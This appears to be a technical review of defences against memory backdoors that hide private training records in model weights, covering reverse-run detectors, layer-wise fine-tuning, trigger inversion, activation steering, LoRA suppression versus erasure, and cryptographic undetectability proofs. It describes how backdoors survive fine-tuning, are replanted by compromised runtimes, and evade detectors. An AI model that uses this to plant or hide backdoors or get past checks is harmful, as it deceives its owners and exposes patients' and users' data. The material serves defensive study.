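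Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, was no better at removing the stored data. When Amit and colleagues raised the penalty on the CIFAR-10 transformer from 0.001 to 0.1, the model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 66.0%, but the typical error in the stolen pixels rose only from about 4% to 7% of the brightness range.

### Running the model backwards

Amit and colleagues also built a detector for their attack. The defender reverses the network, feeds in a list of random numbers e, and adjusts the list until the output resembles the average image x̄ of the dataset:

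e ← e − α ∇ₑ ‖f′(e) − x̄‖²

Here f′ is the reversed network and α is the step size. The model's score is the mean squared error between the output and x̄ after 300 steps. A network that has learned to produce images when run in reverse should get close to x̄, while a clean one should not. The defender doesn't need to know the stored images or how they are numbered.

| Model | Mean score, clean | Mean score, infected |
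|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, CelebA faces | 3.596 | 0.002 |

The infected models score lower, as expected. Amit and colleagues state the opposite rule, that scores above a limit should be flagged, which must be a mistake. The AUC was 0.95 for the fully connected network and 1.0 for the other four.

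These figures come from 20 trials per model. Most clean models' scores barely varied between trials, which suggests that each model was trained once and searched 20 times. If so, the AUC is little guide to how much clean models differ from one another.

Amit and colleagues set the limit by adding noise to the average image until its content is no longer visible and measuring the resulting error, which is about 0.023 for MNIST. With this limit, they report 10% false positives for the fully connected network. But its clean versions all scored about 0.031, above the limit, so the 10% were more likely missed infections, and the paper probably reversed the two labels, just as it reversed the rule.

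The detector relies on the model having memorised many images. It also needs extra computing power and software that can reverse any architecture a user might submit.

Running the same search forwards would probably not expose a memory backdoor. A reversed CIFAR-10 classifier turns ten numbers into 3,072 pixel values, and adjusting ten numbers will almost never make a clean network produce a picture. A CIFAR-100 classifier run forwards has 3,072 adjustable inputs and only 100 outputs, so the search could probably make even a clean classifier return something close to an average patch. A low score would then no longer be a sign of infection.

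### Fine-tuning before export

An owner who can't find stored data may still be able to overwrite it by training the model further on the main task alone. Amit and colleagues tried this with the attacker's training settings. Five passes through the data significantly damaged the stored images in convolutional networks, but not those in fully connected networks or transformers. Amit and colleagues suggest this is because convolutional layers have fewer parameters and are less able to serve two tasks at once.

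Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, made the method more aggressive. They vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from layer to layer:

ηₗ = η_first · (η_last / η_first)^((l − 1)/(L − 1))

L is the number of layers, η_first is 0.01 and η_last is 0.0001. A five-layer network would have learning rates of 0.01, 0.0032, 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.0001. The large steps disrupt the early layers, which a reversed model uses last to produce the finished image. The small steps preserve the later layers, which matter most for classification.

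The tests used three medical datasets: DermaMNIST (small pictures of skin lesions), ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) and MIMIC-CXR (larger chest X-rays). Each infected model had stored 1,000 images with the Transpose attack, or 100 for MIMIC-CXR. All figures are percentages, and AUC here measures performance on the main task.

| Dataset | Measure | No treatment | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Higher rates in early layers |
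|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | SSIM of stolen images | 95.6 | 73.2 | 38.1 | 11.5 |
| | AUC | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| | Accuracy | 72.7 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| ChestMNIST | SSIM of stolen images | 85.4 | 61.1 | 55.1 | 20.7 |
| | AUC | 67.9 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| | Accuracy | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | SSIM of stolen images | 71.2 | 54.2 | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| | AUC | 49.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
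| | Accuracy | 64.6 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 55.3 |

Pruning, which here meant deleting the smallest weights in the last convolutional layer, removed more of the stored images than ordinary fine-tuning did. But it left far more of them than fine-tuning with higher learning rates in the early layers, which took only 27% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

The DermaMNIST result is the clearest because the infected model performed well on its main task and continued to do so. The infected MIMIC-CXR model had an AUC of 49.7%, no better than guessing, so a platform that checks models before export would probably have rejected it. AUC rose on the two X-ray datasets largely because the attack had left those models poorly trained.

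Thellier and colleagues also checked whether a thief could still use the damaged images. They trained a new classifier on the stolen DermaMNIST images with the correct labels. Its AUC was 81.7% when the images came from the untreated model and 51.1% when they came from the treated one.

The other attack they tested, Data Exfiltration by Compression (DEC), compresses each image to 512 numbers and writes each number into the last 16 bits of a different parameter. A ResNet18 classifier, with about 11 million parameters, can hold 21,820 images this way, but every kind of fine-tuning they tried destroyed the stored images.

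But the higher rates in early layers also ruined one model in the DEC test on MIMIC-CXR. The method failed to restore main-task performance in DenseNet121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Thellier and colleagues think this structure is more sensitive to disruption. Gentler fine-tuning would have been enough against DEC, but a model's owner doesn't know which attack to expect, so they have to measure performance on the main task after treatment and adjust the rates.

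Thellier and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt. Their version of DEC loses precision even without any defence, and an error-correcting code might survive fine-tuning better. In preliminary tests, they recovered images more successfully when the model learned its main task around the hidden data, but that variant may be more vulnerable to a defender who sets random weights to zero.

They did not test a backdoor that answers queries. Transpose and DEC both require the attacker to have the weights, and the choice of early layers suits those attacks. In a memory backdoor, the model runs forwards, so the early layers read the trigger and the later ones produce the pixels. Disrupting the early layers might still stop the model from reading the number, which was already VGG-16's weak point. But the image content may be mostly in the later layers, which the method deliberately preserves.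 Fine-tuning also gives no mathematical limit on what remains, unlike differential privacy.

### Payloads that survive fine-tuning

Data in the weights can be less fragile than DEC. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious extension to the runtime, the software that carries out a model's training computations. The extension steals the training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, which take only 14 bits. Companies often keep these settings secret because good ones are expensive to find.

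In the version for published weights, the extension spreads each bit over 1,024 weights. Rahaman and colleagues recovered every bit in all 57 runs. The stored bits also survived up to 200 passes of fine-tuning, the removal of up to half the weights, and a reset of the last bit of every weight. Storing the data changed perplexity by at most 0.0024, so testing the model would not reveal it.

The redundancy that protects these bits takes up a lot of space. At 1,024 weights per bit, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 6.8 million bits, or fewer than 300 uncompressed CIFAR-100 photographs. That is a small part of a typical image collection, but plenty for passwords or diagnoses. An owner who adds noise or fine-tunes can therefore prevent bulk theft through simple encodings, but an attacker could still steal a few important facts.

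Another version, much closer to a memory backdoor, trains a language model to answer nine ordinary-looking questions with English words that encode the settings. The answers stayed intact through five passes of clean fine-tuning and began to degrade at ten. This is the most relevant evidence on how a query-answering payload withstands fine-tuning, although nine short answers are much easier to retain than thousands of records. A model close to its capacity would probably forget sooner.

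Rahaman and colleagues accept that clean fine-tuning works in principle, but point out that a compromised runtime can plant the answers again during the last round of training. Any clean-up that runs on the attacker's software has the same problem, so an owner has to fine-tune on a separate system.

### Searching for a trigger

Instead of altering the weights, a defender can search for an input that switches the backdoor on. The best-known method of trigger inversion for image classifiers is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to t:

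minimise over m and q: Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·q), t) + λ|m|

The mask m determines where the patch goes, q is its pattern, and |m| is its size. In a clean model, every class needs a fairly large patch. If an attacker has planted a small trigger for one class, the search finds a much smaller patch for that class.

The defender then measures how unusual the smallest patch is. Suppose the median patch size is 99 pixels, the median deviation from it is 5, and one class needs only 20 pixels. The anomaly index is then (99 − 20) / (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 10.7, above the usual limit of 2. The 1.4826 is a standard scaling constant.

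Neural Cleanse fails when the trigger isn't a small patch. Rahaman and colleagues tested it on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave the infected models an anomaly index between 1.1 and 1.4, about the same as for clean models, so it detected none of the infected ones. After pruning, WaNet still succeeded about 98% of the time.

For language models, the search space is the main obstacle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching them all by getting the model to leak its planted examples:

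1. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. They group similar outputs and look for strings that recur within a group.
3. They place each recurring string before ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger: low output entropy, answers unlike the normal ones, and an attention pattern in which the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
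4. They test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

A defender often doesn't need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time in a small Gemma model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train the model to ignore such inexact triggers.

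Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor reacts to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, though the test used one sampling setting and short outputs, so it was less thorough than the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internals when the harmful behaviour was already known. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

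### What changes with thousands of triggers

None of these tests involved an index of records. Some of the assumptions behind trigger inversion hold for a memory backdoor, and others don't.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a memory backdoor? |
|---|---|
| One trigger forces the same answer on many inputs | No for the published image triggers, which fill the whole picture; possibly for text |
| The defender can try every possible target | No, unless the owner uses the training records as targets |
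| The same trigger recurs in many planted examples | No, although a fixed phrase may recur |
| The model has memorised its planted examples | Yes, since this is the attacker's aim |
| A trigger makes the output nearly certain | Probably for text, but not for image classifiers |

Neural Cleanse depends on the first two assumptions. It searches for an unusually small change to the input that makes the model predict one particular class, but a memory backdoor has no target class.

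The scanner for language models has a better chance, because the published text trigger begins with a fixed phrase. If the model leaked enough planted examples, the phrase would recur, each time followed by a different code. The scanner might discard the codes, since it keeps only strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. But a person reading the outputs would notice the pattern. If each trigger were a different ordinary sentence, the outputs would not contain this pattern.

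An owner who has the private data can also check the leaked outputs against it. Even a clean model would produce some matches, so it helps to compare the suspect model with one trained on the same data using trusted code. If the suspect model leaks much more, somebody may have tampered with it, and the owner should not release it whether or not they did.

A large index also makes a lucky guess more likely. An owner who knew the phrase and the format of the published text trigger would need to try about 430,000 random codes, on average, to hit one of 10,000 records, which is feasible on a small language model. Without the format, guessing has almost no chance of working. A trigger with one digit wrong might also return a neighbouring record and still reveal the backdoor.

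### Steering the model's activations

A defender can also monitor or change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that used a simple classifier on these activations to detect when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. The classifier had an AUC above 0.99, even though the researchers built it from general questions that didn't contain the trigger.

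A defender who can recognise a backdoor this way may still be unable to switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 blog post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues took the direction in activation space that this classifier uses and added or subtracted it while running 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. This worked no better than using random directions, and no single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

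*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one possible reason. It studies models that switch to French or German when they read a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing different features suppressed the switch.

Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction they calculated from the trigger itself. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives a formula for such a direction:

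d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Here μ_trig and μ_clean are the average activations for inputs with and without the trigger. In a memory backdoor, averaging over many triggers would largely cancel out what identifies each record and leave what the triggers have in common. If the model first detects that an input is a trigger and then decodes its number, removing the common part could disable the whole index. If it handles each trigger separately, there may be no common part to remove. No study cited here has measured which of these happens. A defender would also need some of the triggers to calculate the direction.

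In two methods, the defender plants a known trigger to use in place of the attacker's unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes adding a harmless backdoor and then training the model to ignore its trigger, in the hope that the model will also ignore the attacker's. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor can remove several others. This would be useful against an index with thousands of triggers, provided that reciting records uses the same internal mechanism as an ordinary backdoor.

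### Suppressed or erased?

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), a Russian news report from November 2026, described three new ways to disarm backdoors in language models (Antipov, 2026). One comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026). The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and compares the changes with those in control copies. Components that change for all the backdoors are probably the ones that turn a trigger into a harmful action. The defender suppresses them, then briefly fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks to restore its quality.

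This method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, whereas other methods need one or the other. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the base model is trustworthy, so it would not protect a developer if the publisher of that model is the attacker.

LoRA-Patch and another of the methods in the news report work on LoRA adapters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the base model unchanged and adds an adapter, which is a set of small corrections to the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product BA of two thin matrices. The method in the news report finds the directions in the adapter that produce the trigger's effect and removes them. According to Antipov, it cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10% without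 retraining.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested whether such methods really remove the backdoor. In their own basic version, they append phrases to prompts and measure how each part of the adapter responds. They then remove the strongest direction u:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

This lowered the attack's success rate from 60.4% to zero in less than five seconds. It worked even when the appended phrases were polite ones such as "thank you", so the defender didn't need to know the trigger.

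Fu and Gao then retrained the cleaned adapter on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time after one pass on adapters cleaned with NEEDLE, LoRA-Patch or the method from the news report. A clean model needed a second pass to learn the backdoor from the same five examples. The backdoor returned faster in the cleaned adapters, which is evidence that part of it had survived. Fu and Gao also designed a stronger method, which removes six directions at once and replaces them with harmless ones. It kept the attack's success rate near zero after the first pass, but the rate was 43% after the second pass in their larger test.

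Luong and Chen found in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA is notably ineffective at removing backdoors from a poisoned base model, because its corrections are too weak compared with the original weights and point in the wrong directions.

The difference between suppression and erasure matters more for a memory backdoor than for the attacks in these tests. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor already knows the harmful answer, so stopping the model from giving it solves most of the problem. A memory backdoor outputs private records, and a model that no longer responds to triggers may still contain them. An attacker who has the weights might be able to restore access by retraining the model. Fu and Gao didn't store any records, so their results don't show how many could be recovered this way.

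Suppression may therefore be enough for a model that outsiders can only query, since they can't retrain it, but not for one that the owner publishes or sends to a federated server. If the private data went only into an adapter, the owner can delete the adapter and be certain the records are gone, because the base model never saw them. The owner then has to repeat the fine-tuning with code they trust.

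## Does theory rule out reliable detection?

Detectors look for traces that backdoors leave, such as an unusually small trigger or a set of memorised examples. Attackers have often found ways to avoid leaving particular traces, so cryptographers have asked whether a backdoor could evade every test that a defender has time to run. They have proved that it could for certain kinds of model. However, the backdoors in those proofs only change a model's predictions, while a memory backdoor also has to store training data.

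### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the question a precise form. Imagine a referee who tosses a coin, trains a model either honestly or with a backdoor, and hands it to a detector. The detector's advantage is

advantage = |Pr[it flags a backdoored model] − Pr[it flags a clean model]|

A detector that flags 62% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12. If both kinds are equally common, it is right 56% of the time.

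Backdoored and clean models are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient detector can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input. The proofs show that an efficient detector that did better than this could be used to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are that hard, so each result rests on the assumption that its problem is.

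### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

The broadest result of Goldwasser and colleagues covers any classifier, but only against a defender with black-box access. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, and if it is, the backdoor activates. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so testing the model on them is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor. To find an input that triggers it, a defender would have to forge a signature, which the scheme is designed to make infeasible without the secret key.

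If each guess had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing the check, a defender who sent a billion queries a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of success. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights could find the signature check but still couldn't produce a trigger.

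Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its parameters. This includes networks with a memory backdoor, so fine-tuning by gradient descent would not remove the stored records. However, such a network should be easy to spot, because an owner who fine-tuned it would see that it learned nothing. Adding a layer is also ruled out for the attacker that Luzon and colleagues consider, who may not change the architecture.

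### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

With white-box access, the 2022 proofs cover only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. One kind uses random Fourier features:

f(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Training adjusts the output weights wᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ keep their random starting values. The attacker runs the usual training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with those random values, giving them a faint pattern along a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie post-quantum cryptography.

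The other kind is a random ReLU network, which replaces the cosine with a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The proof for this kind relies on sparse PCA, the problem of finding slightly higher variance along a direction that involves only a few coordinates.

These networks are very different from the ones companies use, whose training adjusts every layer. The backdoor also gives the attacker less power than it seems to, because in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

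Their own construction allows many layers, but the first must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n whole-number inputs into m numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker picks a secret vector z of plus and minus ones, then draws a matrix that maps z almost to zero, so the inputs x and x + z produce nearly the same output. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n). Ordinary random matrices also have such vectors, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove that somebody planted it. The guarantee is strong only when the compression is extreme. Ignoring constants and logarithms, compressing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-100 photograph into 100 numbers limits the detector's advantage to about 0.18.

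In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to some of the weights of already trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the backdoored model with the clean model plus noise, not with the clean model itself.

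*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that naturally trained models don't contain this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a detector that rejects it rejects a harmless model. Both points are fair, but a platform may be willing to turn away some harmless models. It could refuse any model with unexplained noise, and the proof would not apply.

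Eggen and colleagues instead strengthened a direction that the trained network already used to separate two classes. For one pair of blood cell types, this raised the trigger's success rate from 19% to 96% and left overall accuracy at 98%. Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers, missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can find the backdoor.

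Program obfuscation gives a more general white-box result. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that an attacker can use one to hide a backdoor in any neural network, if one-way functions and such obfuscators exist. Their language-model version also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. The proof requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models too, for instance to protect trade secrets. Current obfuscators are far too slow for this, and a customer could refuse obfuscated models.

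### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) questioned whether backdoors can be reliably detected, using an argument that doesn't rely on cryptography. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the trained model then tended to label an image as a cat when they added a hat to it. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet without any tampering, because of the photographs already in the tennis ball class. A defender can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. The examples don't prove this for every dataset, but they are convincing.

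Each defence therefore makes an assumption, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when k other examples with it are in the training set. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the attacker could have used that feature instead.

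This assumption probably fails for a memory backdoor. If a trigger belongs to a single record, no other examples share it, so its strength can't be measured. Even a phrase that all the triggers share could look weak, because learning one patient's record barely helps a model predict another's.

In another respect, a memory backdoor is less ambiguous than an ordinary one. An ordinary backdoor's trigger, such as a hat, might be a legitimate clue that a photograph shows a cat, but there is no legitimate reason for a classifier to return a patient's scan. Seeing a stored record in the output would leave the model's owner little doubt that there is a backdoor, but it is difficult to find the query that produces the record.

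### Checking one input at a time

The impossibility results concern a defender who inspects a model before use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which the defender has a particular input and must decide whether it is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
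2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer at x* but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and nobody could tell which was the original.

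A defender can train new functions on small random samples of the suspect model's own answers and have them vote on the input in question. Small samples rarely include an answer that the backdoor changed, so the vote usually recovers the original answer. The method works if ε, the fraction of inputs whose answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1/v. Here v is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3. The constants in the proof put the defender's chance of error at about 15vε, or 1.5% if v = 1,000 and the backdoor changes the answer to one input in a million. Large neural networks often have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of parameters, so for them the bound would be useful only if the backdoor changed an extremely small fraction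 of answers.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much faster defence. The defender checks how many questions led to the answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve such a deep endpoint, in either the original tree or the altered one.

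Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, assuming one-way functions and obfuscation. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, the trigger, and hide the change so well that even a defender who is given that input cannot recognise it as the trigger.

The positive results don't directly cover the memory backdoors of Luzon and colleagues, because they designed their triggers instead of drawing them at random from ordinary inputs. But the designed triggers are mostly black images, which a simple entropy check catches.

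### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove any backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The methods need only black-box access to the suspect model, and assume nothing about it except good average accuracy, which the defender can test. Their only security assumption is that the correct answers follow a simple pattern.

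If the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender can estimate the answer to a customer's input without running the model on that input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the model on them, and extends a straight line through the two outputs to the customer's input. Suppose the input is 10, and the model outputs 15 at 7 and 9 at 4. The line through these outputs gives 21 at 10, even if a backdoor would have made the model output 500 there. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median guards against a few wrong outputs.

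A second method builds a whole clean model. It applies to Fourier-heavy functions, which are sums of a few patterns of yes-or-no inputs, each with a substantial weight. A backdoor that changes one answer in a thousand can shift each weight by at most 0.002, so the defender can still find the important patterns by querying the suspect model and then estimate their weights from fresh data.

The table lists the functions that both groups' results cover. In the last three rows, the class describes the correct answers rather than the suspect model.

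| Class of functions | What a defender can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension v | Recognise a trigger, given unlimited computing time | The backdoor changes far less than 1/v of inputs |
| Efficiently learnable classes | Recognise a trigger efficiently | The backdoor changes a small enough share of inputs |
| Decision trees of moderate size | Recognise a trigger by running the tree once | Inputs are uniformly random |
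| All circuits of moderate size | Nothing efficient | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Fourier-heavy functions | Build a clean model | Inputs are uniformly random |
| Linear functions | Compute a clean answer to one query | Inputs are uniformly random in a bounded convex region |
| Polynomials of degree k in n variables | Compute a clean answer to one query | Errors may grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ |

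Removal should also work on stored records when its conditions hold. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the clean model comes from nearly the same distribution whatever the suspect model contained, so someone with the clean model can learn almost nothing about records hidden in the suspect one. The fresh data could still leak slightly through the estimated weights, so it shouldn't include the records the owner wants to protect.

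The linear method gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps triggers away from the model, but the attacker can still control the answer within a small margin of error. Variations within that margin might carry data unless the owner rounds them away. An improved version prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer if the errors in the true labels are not malicious.

None of this yet protects an image classifier, because no linear function of the pixels separates cats from dogs well. Even when the correct answers are a linear function of the inputs, the basic method can multiply errors by up to 20n, where n is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the suspect model's errors would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the errors the owner can accept.

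### Do the impossibility results cover stored records?

The black-box result probably extends to memory backdoors, although the 2022 proof concerns changed predictions. The argument doesn't depend on what the model does after it accepts a signature, so the model could return a memorized record instead of a wrong class. A defender would still have to forge a signature to find a query that triggers this. However, the construction adds a signature check beside the classifier, and nobody has shown that a network could learn such a check through training if the attacker can't change its architecture. The attacker also has to send triggers to extract records, and the construction doesn't hide the model's answers from an owner who monitors them.

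The proofs for frozen random weights apply much less well to memory backdoors. In those proofs, the attacker chooses a secret key and hides it in the random numbers. A memory backdoor must give the attacker information they don't already have, but the key contains nothing about the training data. The key is also small. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-100 photograph, the key used by Bogdanov and colleagues, a vector z, has 3,072 bits, an eighth of the size of one uncompressed photograph.

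Obfuscation comes closer to ruling out reliable detection, because a program that nobody can read could contain stored records. But the usual guarantee that obfuscated programs can't be told apart applies only to programs of equal size. Every model without stored records would therefore need padding as large as the records, and customers might well question that padding.

Research on bulk storage has instead relied on hiding the attack's code. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes GradLock, which embeds training data in a model's parameters and aims to recover it pixel for pixel. The attacker puts the malicious logic in ordinary-looking parts of the training code, such as the module that loads the data. This makes the code harder to inspect but doesn't prove that the changes to the weights are undetectable.

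A proof about a model's answers may be more relevant than the proofs about its weights. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier theorem about a malicious language model that hides messages in its answers. No efficient filter can detect the messages if the recipient can solve a problem that the filter can't. A hidden message could be part of a private record, but an answer can't hide more information than its own entropy. If a 100-token answer has two bits of entropy per token, it can hide at most 200 bits, so a 1,000-bit record needs at least five such answers.

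Existing definitions of data theft don't quite fit a memory backdoor either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines training data extraction as an attack by someone who queries the model but doesn't modify its parameters. Villa and colleagues define confidentiality through a game in which the attacker knows all the training records but one and has two candidates for the last. The attacker must use the trained model to work out which candidate was in the training data.

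They argue that a useful model can't satisfy this definition. If replacing one record made almost no difference, replacing all of them one after another would make little difference too. A classifier would then be much the same even if every cat were labeled "dog". The game also assumes honest training code. A definition for memory backdoors would have to measure how much more a model reveals after tampered training than after honest training.

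### Can a defender measure the storage?

If an attacker can recover any one of 2ᴿ possible sets of target records exactly, training must be able to produce at least 2ᴿ different models. Otherwise two sets would lead to the same model, and the attacker couldn't tell which one it held. A memory backdoor must therefore store at least R bits in the model, unlike a backdoor that needs only a short key.

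The counting argument doesn't show that anyone can detect the footprint. Clean parameters also depend on the training data and on random starting values, and they take up the same space on disk as backdoored ones. Where clean training leaves purely random numbers in the weights, someone without the key couldn't distinguish encrypted data from those numbers. Trained weights have more structure than random numbers, but no one knows exactly what distribution clean ones follow.

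For a matrix of random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a range for the eigenvalues, which measure how much the numbers vary in different directions. A planted pattern can push an eigenvalue outside that range, but so can anything useful the model has learned. Eggen and colleagues argue that a defender can't tell which happened without a clean model for comparison. Their argument is about a single planted direction. Thousands of stored images should disturb the weights more, but we can only guess whether they do so in a recognisable way.

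Accuracy and training time have the same weakness as signs of a backdoor, because a defender needs to know what values are normal. Eggen and colleagues assume a customer who lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train a clean model. This assumption fits a company that buys a finished classifier better than a hospital that holds its own records and could train a comparison model with code it trusts. But if the hospital can train a full comparison model, it can release that model and discard the suspect one.

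A less demanding option is to set aside some records at random before training. The owner could later search for inputs that make the model return the training records, and for inputs that make it return the held-out ones. If the search works much better on the training records, the model has kept information about them, and the owner doesn't need a clean model for comparison. This may not work for image classifiers, where a search can probably force almost any output. It also wouldn't find a trigger protected by a signature, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

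Small secrets are even harder to find this way. A 16-digit card number contains only 53 bits, which an attacker could spread thinly over many weights, as Rahaman and colleagues did with training settings. Even an accurate measurement of how much a model has stored probably wouldn't reveal one extra card number among millions of parameters.

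## Can securing the training process stop data from being stored?

An owner who can't measure what a model has stored can still control what goes into it. If a record never enters the parameters, nobody can extract it, however well the attacker hides the trigger. Prevention also avoids the main difficulty of testing a finished model. As Microsoft points out, a backdoored language model behaves normally under almost all conditions. But an attacker can reach the training process through the code, the data, the base model or a federated server, and most preventive measures protect only one of these.

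### Reviewing the training code

The published image backdoor needs little code, but some of that code serves no purpose in training a classifier. It numbers the training images, draws a trigger for each number and penalises the model when its class scores differ from the pixel values of a photograph. A reviewer who knew about memory backdoors would probably question the last step.

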